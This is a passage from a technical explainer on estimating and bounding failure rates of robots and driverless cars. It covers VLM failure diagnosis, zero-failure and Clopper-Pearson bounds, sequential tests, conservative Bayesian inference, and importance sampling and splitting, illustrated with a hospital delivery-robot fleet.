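The hospital's trial produced 400 interventions in ten days, too many to investigate in detail by hand. Researchers have trained vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in words, to explain robot failures. AHA (2024), an early example, took a sequence of images and returned a written explanation.

Newer work has focused on better training data. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) created failures by altering successful runs, both in simulation and in recordings of real robots. Adding a model trained on these failures to a robot's control system increased the robot's task success. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 5,202 real robot runs to produce 58,128 questions and answers about what went wrong and how to correct it.

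Better task success doesn't prove the explanations are right, because a second attempt may succeed for another reason. Bonin and colleagues note that researchers usually score explanations with a classifier or by their similarity to a reference answer. A wrong explanation can still score well on similarity, since "the grip was too weak" closely resembles "the grip was too strong" but calls for the opposite repair.

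Bonin and colleagues knew the true causes of the failures in their own experiment, so they could check a model's diagnoses. They asked Qwen3-VL 8B, a vision-language model, whether a particular hand had acted too late, and used AUC to measure how well its answers separated late attempts from ones where the push was too weak. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. Across three wordings of the question, AUC ranged from 47% to 98% for the hand with the key and from 37% to 97% for the hand on the door. An investigator who tried only one wording could get a fluent answer that was no better than a guess.

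Sensor readings can also suggest the wrong cause. When the hand with the key was late, the other hand pushed exactly as usual but the door stayed shut. The pushing hand's sensor readings looked like those from a push that was too weak. A robot that relied on them would push harder, which would not fix the timing and could be dangerous near a patient.

Some causes left no trace. When the hand with the key was late, no passive sensor could show whether the push was also too weak, because the answer depended on a hidden property of the lock. A method that always named one cause repaired 211 of 386 failures within two attempts. Another method corrected the more obvious cause first and, if that failed, corrected both. It repaired 297, as many as a method that was told the true cause. These results come from scripted arms in simulation, and sensor readings became much less informative when the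 arms started at random times.

Replay can test an automated explanation. In *MAGMA-GEN* (2026), when a model suggests a correction, the system restores the simulator to the moment before the mistake, tries the correction and lets the robot continue. The hospital could have a vision-language model suggest causes for all 400 interventions, then replay the most serious ones.

### When there are no components to blame

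Exponent could examine tracking, collision detection and the map separately because they were separate components of Cruise's software. An end-to-end policy uses a single network to turn images into motor commands, and Feng and colleagues report that such models now control high-level robot behaviour. If the network produces no list of detected people, its log may look the same whether it missed the patient or detected the patient and drove on.

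Dividing failures into categories doesn't settle what caused them. The 2025 evaluation of robot arms attributed about a quarter of 180 failures to the model and the rest to the task. Yet *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* traces failed grasps to problems such as imprecise spatial estimates, which also come from the model.

Investigators can look for the cause of a failure by changing the input and measuring how the system's behaviour changes. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes one object at a time from simulated road scenes and measures how the car's driving changes. It uses the results to challenge the common practice of treating the objects that receive the most weight inside a network as the causes of its behaviour. Removing an object is easy in that study because the driving model works from a list of objects. Erasing a patient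 from a robot's camera image is harder, because the edited patch may also affect what the robot does.

Looking inside the network can also mislead, because a network can contain the right information without using it. Bonin and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL's internal state identified the late hand almost perfectly, even when its answers didn't. Showing the model a successful attempt first improved its answers, but removing the internal signal that best identified the late hand changed the AUC of those improved answers by less than one percentage point.

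For an end-to-end robot, the hospital may have to settle for a less specific cause, such as "the model fails when the camera is crooked". That is enough to justify giving the filter its own sensor. Retraining the model would be a less certain fix, because it could change the robot's behaviour everywhere.

### What the repair does to the estimate

Suppose the investigators confirm that the shared camera causes the injuries. The hospital gives the filter its own laser scanner and adds a daily check of the camera's alignment. Engineers expect the share of dangerous motions with a common cause to fall from 5% to 0.1%. With the model, filter and monitor otherwise unchanged, the calculation becomes:

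**Before: 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) × 0.24 ≈ 12 injuries per million deliveries**

**After: 0.001 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001) × 0.24 ≈ 0.5 injuries per million deliveries**

The yearly total would fall from about 45 injuries to about 2, which is below the target. But the factor of 0.24 assumes that the monitor catches 80% of common-cause failures in time. If it catches none, the repaired fleet still misses the target:

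| Common-cause failures caught in time | Injuries per million before the repair | Injuries per million after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 0.5 |
| None | 50 | 1.2 |

These figures exclude false alarms, which add one injury per million deliveries even at a rate of 1%. The total would then be 1.5 injuries per million, so the hospital would also need fewer false alarms or a gentler fallback.

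The 0.1% is itself a prediction, and staging another 100 dangerous motions with dummies would not be enough to confirm it. If the true share were 1%, the filter would still stop the robot all 100 times in about one out of three such tests. At 1%, the modelled rate would be 2.6 injuries per million deliveries, more than twice the target.

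## Upper bounds on failure rates from real trials

The engineers predict that the repaired fleet will injure about 0.5 people per million deliveries, before counting false alarms. That prediction is the product of several estimates, any of which could be wrong. A trial with real deliveries tests the whole system at once, including failure modes nobody has thought of. The results give an upper confidence bound on the failure rate, calculated so that it would be above the true rate in a stated share of repeated trials, usually 95%.

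### No failures in *n* trials

Suppose every trial has the same probability *p* of failing, whatever happened in the trials before it. One trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

The 3 in the shortcut 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. The exact upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The shortcut gives 15% and 6%, and it gets closer to the exact bound as *n* grows.

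For the hospital, *p* is one in a million, so the trial needs 3.0 million deliveries without an injury, which would take the whole fleet 300 days.

The 95% confidence level means that a fleet that injures one person per million deliveries on average would complete 3.0 million deliveries without injuring anyone in about one trial out of 20. A fleet with a clean record doesn't necessarily have a 95% probability of meeting the target, because that probability also depends on how likely the fleet was to meet it before the trial.

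If the verified region covers nine deliveries in ten, the hospital needs only about 300,000 failure-free deliveries from outside that region. Ordinary service would still take 300 days to produce them, because only one delivery in ten falls outside the region. The hospital therefore saves time only if it can stage these deliveries.

### Allowing for a few failures

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the same reasoning to a record with *k* failures. It is the failure rate *p* at which the chance of *k* or fewer failures in *n* trials is 5%. For 20 trials, the bound rises from 13.9% with no failures to 21.6% with one.

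When failures are rare and trials are many, the Poisson distribution gives almost the same answer with less arithmetic. It needs only *m*, the expected number of failures in the trial:

**e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + m^k/k!) = 0.05**

The solution is *m* = 3.0 for no failures, 4.7 for one and 6.3 for two. Dividing *m* by the number of deliveries gives the bound on the rate. To show a rate below one per million, the hospital therefore needs *m* million deliveries:

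| Injuries allowed | Deliveries needed | Days for the whole fleet | Chance that a fleet with 0.5 injuries per million passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 300 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 474 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 630 | 39% |
| 12 | 19.4 million | 1,944 | 82% |

Published bounds can differ slightly from the results of these formulas because many papers report a two-sided 95% interval. That interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit is higher. For 100 trials without a failure, the two-sided limit is 3.6% and the one-sided limit is 3.0%.

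### Safe systems often fail the test

The last column of the table gives the test's power, the chance that a system that meets the target will pass. If the engineers are right about 0.5 injuries per million, the repaired fleet's injury rate is half the target, but the fleet would fail the zero-injury test 78% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, a fleet would need an injury rate about 13 times lower than the target.

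A longer trial that allows some injuries has more statistical power. If it allowed up to 12 injuries, the 0.5-per-million fleet would pass four times out of five, but the trial would take more than five years and about ten people would be injured.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) required its robot skills to pass an exam of 100 episodes with at least 95 successes and no safety aborts, such as the arm leaving its workspace. Twelve development campaigns reached 95 successes, but five of those failed because they had one to four aborts. The exam has low power to detect rare aborts, since a skill with a true abort rate of 1% would pass the zero-abort rule 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass 13% of the time.

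The paper then tested four borderline skills on 300 new layouts. Two of them had each failed the exam with a single abort. One of these had an abort rate of essentially zero on the new layouts, so it had probably been unlucky. The other had a rate of about 1%, too close to the pass threshold for a zero-abort rule to decide. The remaining two skills, which had failed with two and four aborts, had rates of 3% to 4%, so rejecting them was correct.

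### How many trials robot researchers run

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation often have only 10 to 60 trials. If no trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60. Even 60 trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate almost 50,000 times the hospital's target.

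In *HAF-VLA*, Gu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested humanoid robots on household and industrial tasks and averaged scores over ten runs for each method and task. When a version of the robot's model produced unsafe motions, they stopped the evaluation and entered "Unsafe" instead of a score. This was sensible, but readers can't get a failure rate from the label.

In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) ran 12 trained models twice each on the same ten arrangements of objects to measure how much the results of ten trials can vary. Each model's two totals differed by two successes on average, and 40 of the 120 individual outcomes changed between runs. Two sets of ten trials have to differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

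These studies measure task success rather than harm. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The other 4% were task failures, which might include missed grasps or dropped parts. To bound the injury rate, one would need the number of attempts and the number of injuries. If the robot had made 1,000 attempts without hurting anyone, the upper bound would be about three injuries per 1,000 attempts.

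### Looking at the data early

Before the trial starts, the hospital has to fix how long it will run and how many injuries it will allow. Suppose the hospital plans for 3.0 million deliveries and no injuries, but one person is hurt. The managers then extend the trial to 4.7 million deliveries, the length required if one injury is allowed, and after a second injury they extend it again to 6.3 million.

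Each figure is correct for a trial planned that way from the start, but using them in sequence gives an unsafe fleet three chances to pass. A fleet with exactly one injury per million would pass at the first look 5% of the time, at the second another 2.6%, and at the third another 1.8%. The total is 9.4%, nearly twice the stated 5%. If the managers kept extending the trial forever, such a fleet would eventually pass.

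Sequential tests solve this problem by keeping a running score that stays valid however often anyone looks at it. The hospital could start with a score of 1 and update it after each delivery, using the ratio between two probabilities:

**New score = old score × (probability of the outcome at 0.1 injuries per million ÷ its probability at 1 per million)**

Each harmless delivery raises the score very slightly, and each injury divides it by ten. If the true injury rate is one per million deliveries or higher, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The hospital can therefore check the score every day and approve the fleet as soon as it reaches 20.

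A test that allows the results to be checked at any time can pass the fleet after 3.3 million deliveries with no injuries, 5.9 million with one, or 8.4 million with two. The fixed trials were shorter because they didn't allow this. No valid test at 95% confidence can pass a fleet after fewer than 3.0 million injury-free deliveries, because a fleet exactly at the limit would have more than a 5% chance of completing that few without an injury.

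Early stopping helps much more when the fleet is dangerous. A second score could compare a rate of ten injuries per million with a rate of one per million, and each injury would multiply that score by ten. Two injuries within the first 17 days would push it past 20 and end the trial. The original fleet, with 51 injuries per million, would usually pass 20 within a week.

Snyder and colleagues use a score of this kind to test whether one robot policy is better than another. After each pair of runs, their method multiplies the score by 1 plus a fraction of the difference between the two policies' results. The test can use partial credit, so a robot that completes 90% of a task counts for more than one that never moves.

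On data from more than 4,500 runs on real robots and 2,000 in simulation, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use only success or failure. The hospital could use it to choose between two software versions by comparing, for example, how much distance they keep from people. The better version would still need separate evidence that it injures fewer than one person per million deliveries.

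### When trials are not independent

All these calculations treat deliveries as independent, but the 200 robots share one model and one building. Suppose the hospital polishes its floors one day in 1,000, and on that day the earlier floor-polish fault injures someone in one delivery out of 1,000. The fleet then injures about ten people that day, and its long-run rate is exactly one injury per million deliveries.

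This fleet would pass the zero-injury test 5% of the time if injuries were independent, but it passes 74% of the time because that is the chance that a 300-day trial includes no polishing day. When a fault depends on the day, 3.0 million deliveries amount to only 300 tests, so a trial without injuries shows only that dangerous days make up less than about 1% of all days.

A record with no failures can't show whether failures cluster, but studies with more frequent failures can check. In *Practice Is Not Free* (2026), a robot practised picking and placing over several sessions. After a failed attempt to place an object, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% overall. This shows no sign of clustering, though 13 attempts are enough to detect only a strong effect. The paper still describes its confidence intervals as optimistic because they treat attempts as independent.

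Cowling compared how much results varied between sets of ten trials with how much they would vary if the trials were independent. For one type of model, repeat tests of the same trained model varied 2.2 times as much as independent trials would, although chance could explain the excess. If the excess were real, ten of those trials would provide about as much information as four or five independent ones.

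The order of failures matters too. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) builds doubt about independence into its calculation for driverless cars. For the same number of failures, it requires more driving afterwards if they happened one after another than if they were scattered. This makes sense because a run of failures suggests a lasting cause.

The hospital can reduce the problem by spreading its trial over different seasons, buildings and shifts, and by reporting how many days and corridors it covered along with the number of deliveries. It also has to keep the software unchanged during the trial. An update in month nine would change the system being tested, so the earlier deliveries would count only if someone could argue that the update didn't make the robots more dangerous.

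### Rates too low to test

A hospital with 200 robots in service can complete 3.0 million deliveries in 300 days. A developer with five robots in a pilot before release would need almost 33 years to complete the same trial. To show fewer than one death per billion deliveries, the hospital would need to run all 200 robots for 820 years.

Driverless cars have the same difficulty. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers in the United States, who cause 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational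 Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020).

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release, because some of the goals they considered require hundreds of billions of miles. This conclusion depends on how rare the event is. For example, 300,000 miles without a minor collision are enough to show that such collisions happen less than once every 100,000 miles.

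Aviation engineers had reached a similar conclusion more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails once every 10 billion hours on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

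Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut: fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They fitted a trend to one experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as engineers removed six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Extrapolation doesn't avoid the long wait, because the remaining bugs rarely cause failures.

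Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, expressed the limit as a prediction. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate:

**Chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t), after t₀ hours without one**

After 300 days without a failure, the hospital would have an even chance of another 300. An observer with no prior knowledge must see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a median time to failure of a million hours must essentially have believed that figure before testing.

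Looking back on this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They denied having proposed the fixed numerical limit that later readers attributed to them. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this raised doubts about whether the test set-up could be trusted. They still thought their basic message was right, because some systems had requirements far beyond what anyone could demonstrate before use.

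### Adding evidence from before the trial

The hospital has some evidence before the trial begins, because its engineers have analysed the robots, staged collisions with dummies and given the collision filter its own laser scanner. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with the trial. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the trial results.

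Few engineers could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient prior. This adds assumptions that nobody has checked, and those assumptions can largely determine the estimate when a trial produces few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, need only a few figures for a clean trial:

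- **p**, the failure rate that the system must stay below
- **g**, a stricter goal that the engineers aimed for
- **w**, the confidence before the trial that the system meets the goal

Many different priors fit these figures. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the trial. In that worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, with a rate of exactly *g*. A system that misses the goal has a rate just above *p*, where it is unsafe but has the best chance of a clean record. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is at least:

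**w(1 − g)^n ÷ [w(1 − g)^n + (1 − w)(1 − p)^n]**

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives:

**n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − w)/w] ÷ (p − g)**

The 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's example, with the goal that the vehicles be 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicles meet this goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of the original 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million.

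For the hospital, suppose the goal is 0.1 injuries per million deliveries, ten times better than the target:

| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean deliveries needed | Days for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 million | 571 |
| 50% | 3.3 million | 327 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 173 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 83 |
| 95% | none | 0 |

The Bayesian method requires less testing than the ordinary test's 3.0 million only if the prior confidence exceeds about 56%. The ordinary test limits how often an unsafe fleet would pass, while the Bayesian method gives the probability that this fleet is safe, given the prior.

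### How far the answer depends on the prior

In the last row of the table, the hospital needs no trial because it was already 95% sure. The method uses the worst prior that fits the stated figures, but it can't correct a figure that is too optimistic. Raising the hospital's stated confidence from 80% to 90% halves the size of the trial, and few experts could say which figure is right.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simulation or from verifying a safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a stop. Such a subsystem can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can check it by conventional methods. In a later paper, Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest choosing the starting figure by asking what share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use.

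Littlewood and Strigini had already shown how many past successes this takes. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects, an observer who knows nothing else should put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To justify a probability of 90%, the hospital's supplier would need eight comparable products that all met the goal. Few makers of AI-driven robots could have such a record yet, and an observer could still dispute whether the older products were comparable.

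The length of the trial also depends on the goal, *g*. The engineers predicted 0.5 injuries per million, so a stricter goal might not be justified. With *g* at 0.5, the trial grows from 83 days to 149 at 90% prior confidence, and from 327 to 589 at 50%. If the goal were looser than the target, no amount of testing would be enough, because the prior would give no reason to believe the rate is lower than the goal.

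One injury can also eliminate the advantage. Accounting for injuries requires an estimate of the lowest physically possible rate, which is above zero because a wheel or a brake can always break. Suppose this rate is 0.01 injuries per million deliveries. With 90% prior confidence in a goal of 0.1 per million, the hospital needs 5.4 million deliveries if one injury occurs, compared with 0.83 million if none do. This is more than the 4.7 million required by the ordinary test. Under the worst-case prior, a fleet that meets its goal is now as safe as physically possible, so an injury is strong evidence that the fleet missed its goal. If the lowest possible rate were 0.001 per million, the hospital would need 7.7 million deliveries.

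In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that an analysis that ignores the types of failure can look conservative but be far too optimistic. They considered a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log counts failures without their type, the calculation may show that confidence recovers after a failure with a modest amount of further failure-free operation. If the log records the types, but there is no evidence that both are possible, a single failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no further testing restores it.

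They also examined what happens when the assessor isn't certain that trials are independent. In that case, more clean trials at first raise the worst-case confidence and then lower it, eventually to zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like the result of a long stretch of easy conditions. In the hospital, 300 days without a failure could mean that the robots are safe or that nobody polished the floors. A trial that deliberately includes polished floors can distinguish between these explanations, whereas more days under the same conditions can't.

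## Estimating rare failures by simulation

A simulator can run millions of deliveries without hurting anyone, and it can include as many polished floors as the engineers need. The simplest approach is plain simulation, which draws each scenario as often as it occurs in operation and counts the failures. The engineers predict only 0.5 injuries per million deliveries, and estimating a rate that low by plain simulation takes a very large number of runs.

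### The cost of plain simulation

The relative standard error, *e*, is the typical size of the chance error as a share of the rate itself. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, give the number of runs needed to reach it. For a small failure rate *p*, it is approximately:

**Runs needed ≈ 1 ÷ (p × e²)**

Measuring a rate of 0.5 injuries per million runs to within 10% takes 1 ÷ (0.0000005 × 0.01), or 200 million runs. The precision depends on the number of injuries observed. These runs would produce about 100 injuries, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes only about 25 injuries, or 50 million runs.

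If one simulated delivery took a minute on one processor, 200 million would take 139 days on 1,000 processors, and they would have to be rerun after every software update.

The hospital needs fewer runs if it only wants to show that the rate is below its target. 19.4 million deliveries with no more than 12 injuries would be enough, as in the real trial. But engineers checking whether a new brake lowers the rate from 0.5 to 0.4 need a precise estimate for each design.

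### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes up for its extra dangerous scenarios by giving each run a weight:

**Estimated failure rate = average of f(x) × w(x) over all runs, where w(x) = P(x) ÷ q(x)**

As before, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the scenario's probability in operation. The new term, q(x), is its probability in the test.

Take the wet floors from the earlier example. One delivery in 1,000 crosses a wet patch, and one in 2,000 of those injures someone. The engineers simulate 100,000 deliveries and put a wet patch in half of them:

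- Each wet run has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.
- Each dry run has a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5 = 1.998.
- About 25 of the 50,000 wet runs end in an injury. Suppose none of the dry runs do.
- The estimate is 25 × 0.002 ÷ 100,000, or 0.5 injuries per million deliveries.

With 25 injuries, the relative standard error is 20%. Plain simulation would need 50 million runs for the same precision, 500 times as many.

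In a longer scenario, the tester can change the odds at several moments, and the run's weight is the product of the ratios at those moments. If simulated patients step out ten times as often as usual at one doorway and five times as often at the next, a run in which both step out has a weight of 1/50.

### A confident answer that is too low

Suppose the robots also injure five people per million deliveries on dry floors, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true rate is then 5.5 per million. The chance of seeing none of these injuries in 50,000 dry runs is 78%. If the engineers see none, they will report 0.5 per million with a standard error of 0.1, and they will find no sign of a problem in their results.

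If one dry injury appeared, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to about 20 per million. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the low and high estimates average 5.5 per million over many repetitions, but a hospital that runs the study once will most likely get the low one.

The error can be even harder to notice, as *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves for a case with two separate ways to fail. Suppose a robot's sideways drift follows a bell curve. The robot hits someone if it drifts more than 4.75 standard deviations to the right, which happens about once per million deliveries, or more than 4.26 to the left, which happens about ten times per million.

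Engineers who know only about collisions on the right might centre the simulated drift on 4.75 standard deviations to the right. After 1,000 runs, they would estimate about one collision per million, with a relative standard error of about 7%, when the true rate is 11 per million. Their simulation drifts far enough left to collide only about once in ten billion billion runs, so adding runs would shrink the standard error without correcting the estimate.

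Automated methods don't remove this danger. The cross-entropy method, for example, learns which scenarios to test by working through increasingly rare failures. The method's estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions, according to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025).

### Mixing in ordinary scenarios

A common precaution is to draw only a share, α (alpha), of the test scenarios from the targeted distribution and the rest from ordinary operation. Each scenario's probability of being drawn is then at least 1 − α times its ordinary probability, so no weight can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α).

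In the drift example, a single collision on the left would have had a weight of about 50 trillion. If half of the runs are ordinary, no weight exceeds 2, and a collision on the left occurs about once in 200,000 runs. A study of 1,000 runs would most likely still miss it, but a study of a million would almost certainly find it.

The ordinary runs bring back some of the computation that plain simulation requires. To show that unexpected injuries on dry floors occur less than once per million deliveries, the hospital still needs about 3 million simulated deliveries on dry floors without such an injury.

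As a different precaution, Arief and colleagues propose deliberately overestimating the failure rate. They train a neural network to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, so the probability that a scenario falls inside it is an upper limit on the failure rate. This works if making a dangerous scenario worse in any respect always leaves it dangerous. That isn't always true in a corridor, where a nurse who runs faster may cross the robot's path before the robot reaches her.

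### A certified upper bound

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) takes a set of starting conditions that looks safe in a simplified model, tests it in a more accurate simulator and computes an upper confidence bound on how often it leads to failure.

They first look for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that stands in for the simulator. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome at any untested point and also gives the uncertainty of that prediction. A safe outcome counts as 0 and a failure as 1, so a prediction near 0.5 marks the boundary. The algorithm usually runs the point with the lowest score next:

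**Score = |prediction − 0.5| − κ × uncertainty**

Suppose κ (kappa) is 1. A point with a prediction of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.1 scores 0. A point with a prediction of 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores −0.1, so the algorithm tests it first, even though its prediction is further from the boundary. The algorithm occasionally picks a random point instead, so that it doesn't use all its runs on one stretch of the boundary.

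The next step encloses the predicted failures in a simple many-sided shape. A share α of the test scenarios comes from inside this shape and the rest from ordinary operation. The results then go into this formula:

**Upper bound = A + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7W × ln(2/β) ÷ (3(N − 1))**

- **A** is the weighted average, the estimated failure rate.
- **V** is the variance of the weighted results. It is small when the surrogate has found the right region.
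- **N** is the number of runs.
- **β** (beta) is the accepted chance that the bound is too low, such as 5%.
- **W** is the largest possible weight, 1 ÷ (1 − α).

In the first case study, a car must brake to avoid hitting the car in front. Dietrich and colleagues computed the safe set for a car that brakes hard, slowing by 8 metres per second every second, and then tested that set with a car that slows by only 3. The failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set. The true failure rate, from 100 million plain runs, was 0.845%.

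With ten times as many runs, the gap between the new bound and the true rate shrank by a factor of about ten, compared with about three for the standard bound from plain simulation. The choice of α made almost no difference. The study treated all starting conditions in the set as equally likely, so the 0.845% isn't a crash rate for real traffic.

The second case study is a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, described by 12 variables such as height, speed and tilt. It had to get above 0.92 metres within a second, stay above that height, and not exceed 1.5 metres at any point in the five seconds. With a million runs, α at 0.15 and 99.9999% confidence, the new bound on the failure rate was 1.38% and the standard bound was 1.43%, compared with a true rate of about 1.37%. The surrogate missed some of the failures, and the ordinary runs are included to account for such misses.

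Both failure rates are thousands of times higher than the hospital's target of one in a million, and the advantage doesn't carry over to rates that low. At 95% confidence and α = 0.15, the last term of the formula alone stays above one per million until the test reaches about 10 million runs. If the true rate is 0.5 per million, the bound falls below the target only after more than 20 million runs, while the plain test that allows 12 injuries needs about the same number, 19.4 million. A sharper formula could reduce the number of runs, but ruling out failures outside the targeted region would still take about 3.5 million, because only 85% of the runs are ordinary.

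### Dense reinforcement learning and its successors

On a long drive through traffic, the tester has to decide which of many vehicles should do something dangerous, and when. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to make these decisions. Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed at this kind of task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, and the network learns nothing from uneventful moments. The paper's method removes these moments from the training data. In one experiment, they made up 99.3% of all time steps.

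On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car under test crashed about 0.16 times per million drives in ordinary traffic. Measuring this rate with a 30% margin of error took 190 million drives in plain simulation. In the trained traffic, where the car crashed about three times per thousand drives, the same measurement took an average of 91,000 drives, or 2,100 times fewer. With a real car on a test track and virtual traffic around it, the reported reduction in tests was more than 100,000-fold. These figures exclude the training.

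When the network learned from scenarios it had chosen itself, the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate in the way described above. Feng, Sun and colleagues therefore kept the choice of training scenarios fixed.

Members of the same group have since built a testing programme for outside assessors, described in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). At each moment, the method takes each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make and multiplies its probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash. It adds up these products for each vehicle and makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to perform its dangerous manoeuvres, while the others drive normally.

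*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, it estimated three crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. The laps also exposed an error that left the car stuck at a roundabout, and the developers then fixed the error.

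Autoware crashed so often that about 33,000 miles of plain simulation would estimate its crash rate to within 10%, so it was not a hard test of the method's efficiency. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a harder test on a better system, a commercial self-driving truck system, in which targeted searches found failures when plain simulation found none.

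The simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The method adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble the records, so this match is not independent evidence that the simulator is realistic.

### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a chain of likelier steps. The hospital could use the smallest gap between the robot and a person as its measure of danger:

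1. The engineers simulate 1,000 ordinary deliveries. Suppose the gap falls below 1 metre in 100 of them.
2. They discard the other 900 and copy the 100 survivors until they have 1,000 runs again. Each copy repeats the original up to a certain moment and then continues with new random events.
3. Suppose 100 of these runs come within 60 centimetres. The engineers repeat the process for 35, 20 and 8 centimetres and then for contact, and one run in ten passes each time.
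4. They continue 1,000 runs from the moment of contact, and 500 end in an injury.

Multiplying the shares gives the injury rate:

**(1/10)⁶ × 1/2 = 0.5 injuries per million deliveries**

This takes 7,000 runs. If the copies behaved independently, the relative standard error would be about 23%, and plain simulation would need 36 million runs to match it. Estimating the rate of a failure ten times rarer would take one more round of 1,000 runs, whereas plain simulation would need ten times as many runs as before.

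Engineers rarely know good thresholds in advance, so adaptive versions set them during the test by discarding a fixed share of the runs in each round. Norden and colleagues combined this with importance sampling to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. They estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies splitting to traffic rules, scoring each drive by how close it comes to breaking one.

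Arief and colleagues warn that splitting can also underestimate the failure rate. In the hospital, a child may run out of a doorway into a corridor that had been empty. The gap stays at several metres until the last moment, so the first round discards nearly every run that could have ended this way. All later runs descend from the 100 survivors, most of which may come from the same crowded lift lobby. A measure that also counted nearby doorways would keep more of the discarded runs, but engineers would choose it only if they had already thought of a child running out.

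### From near misses to crashes

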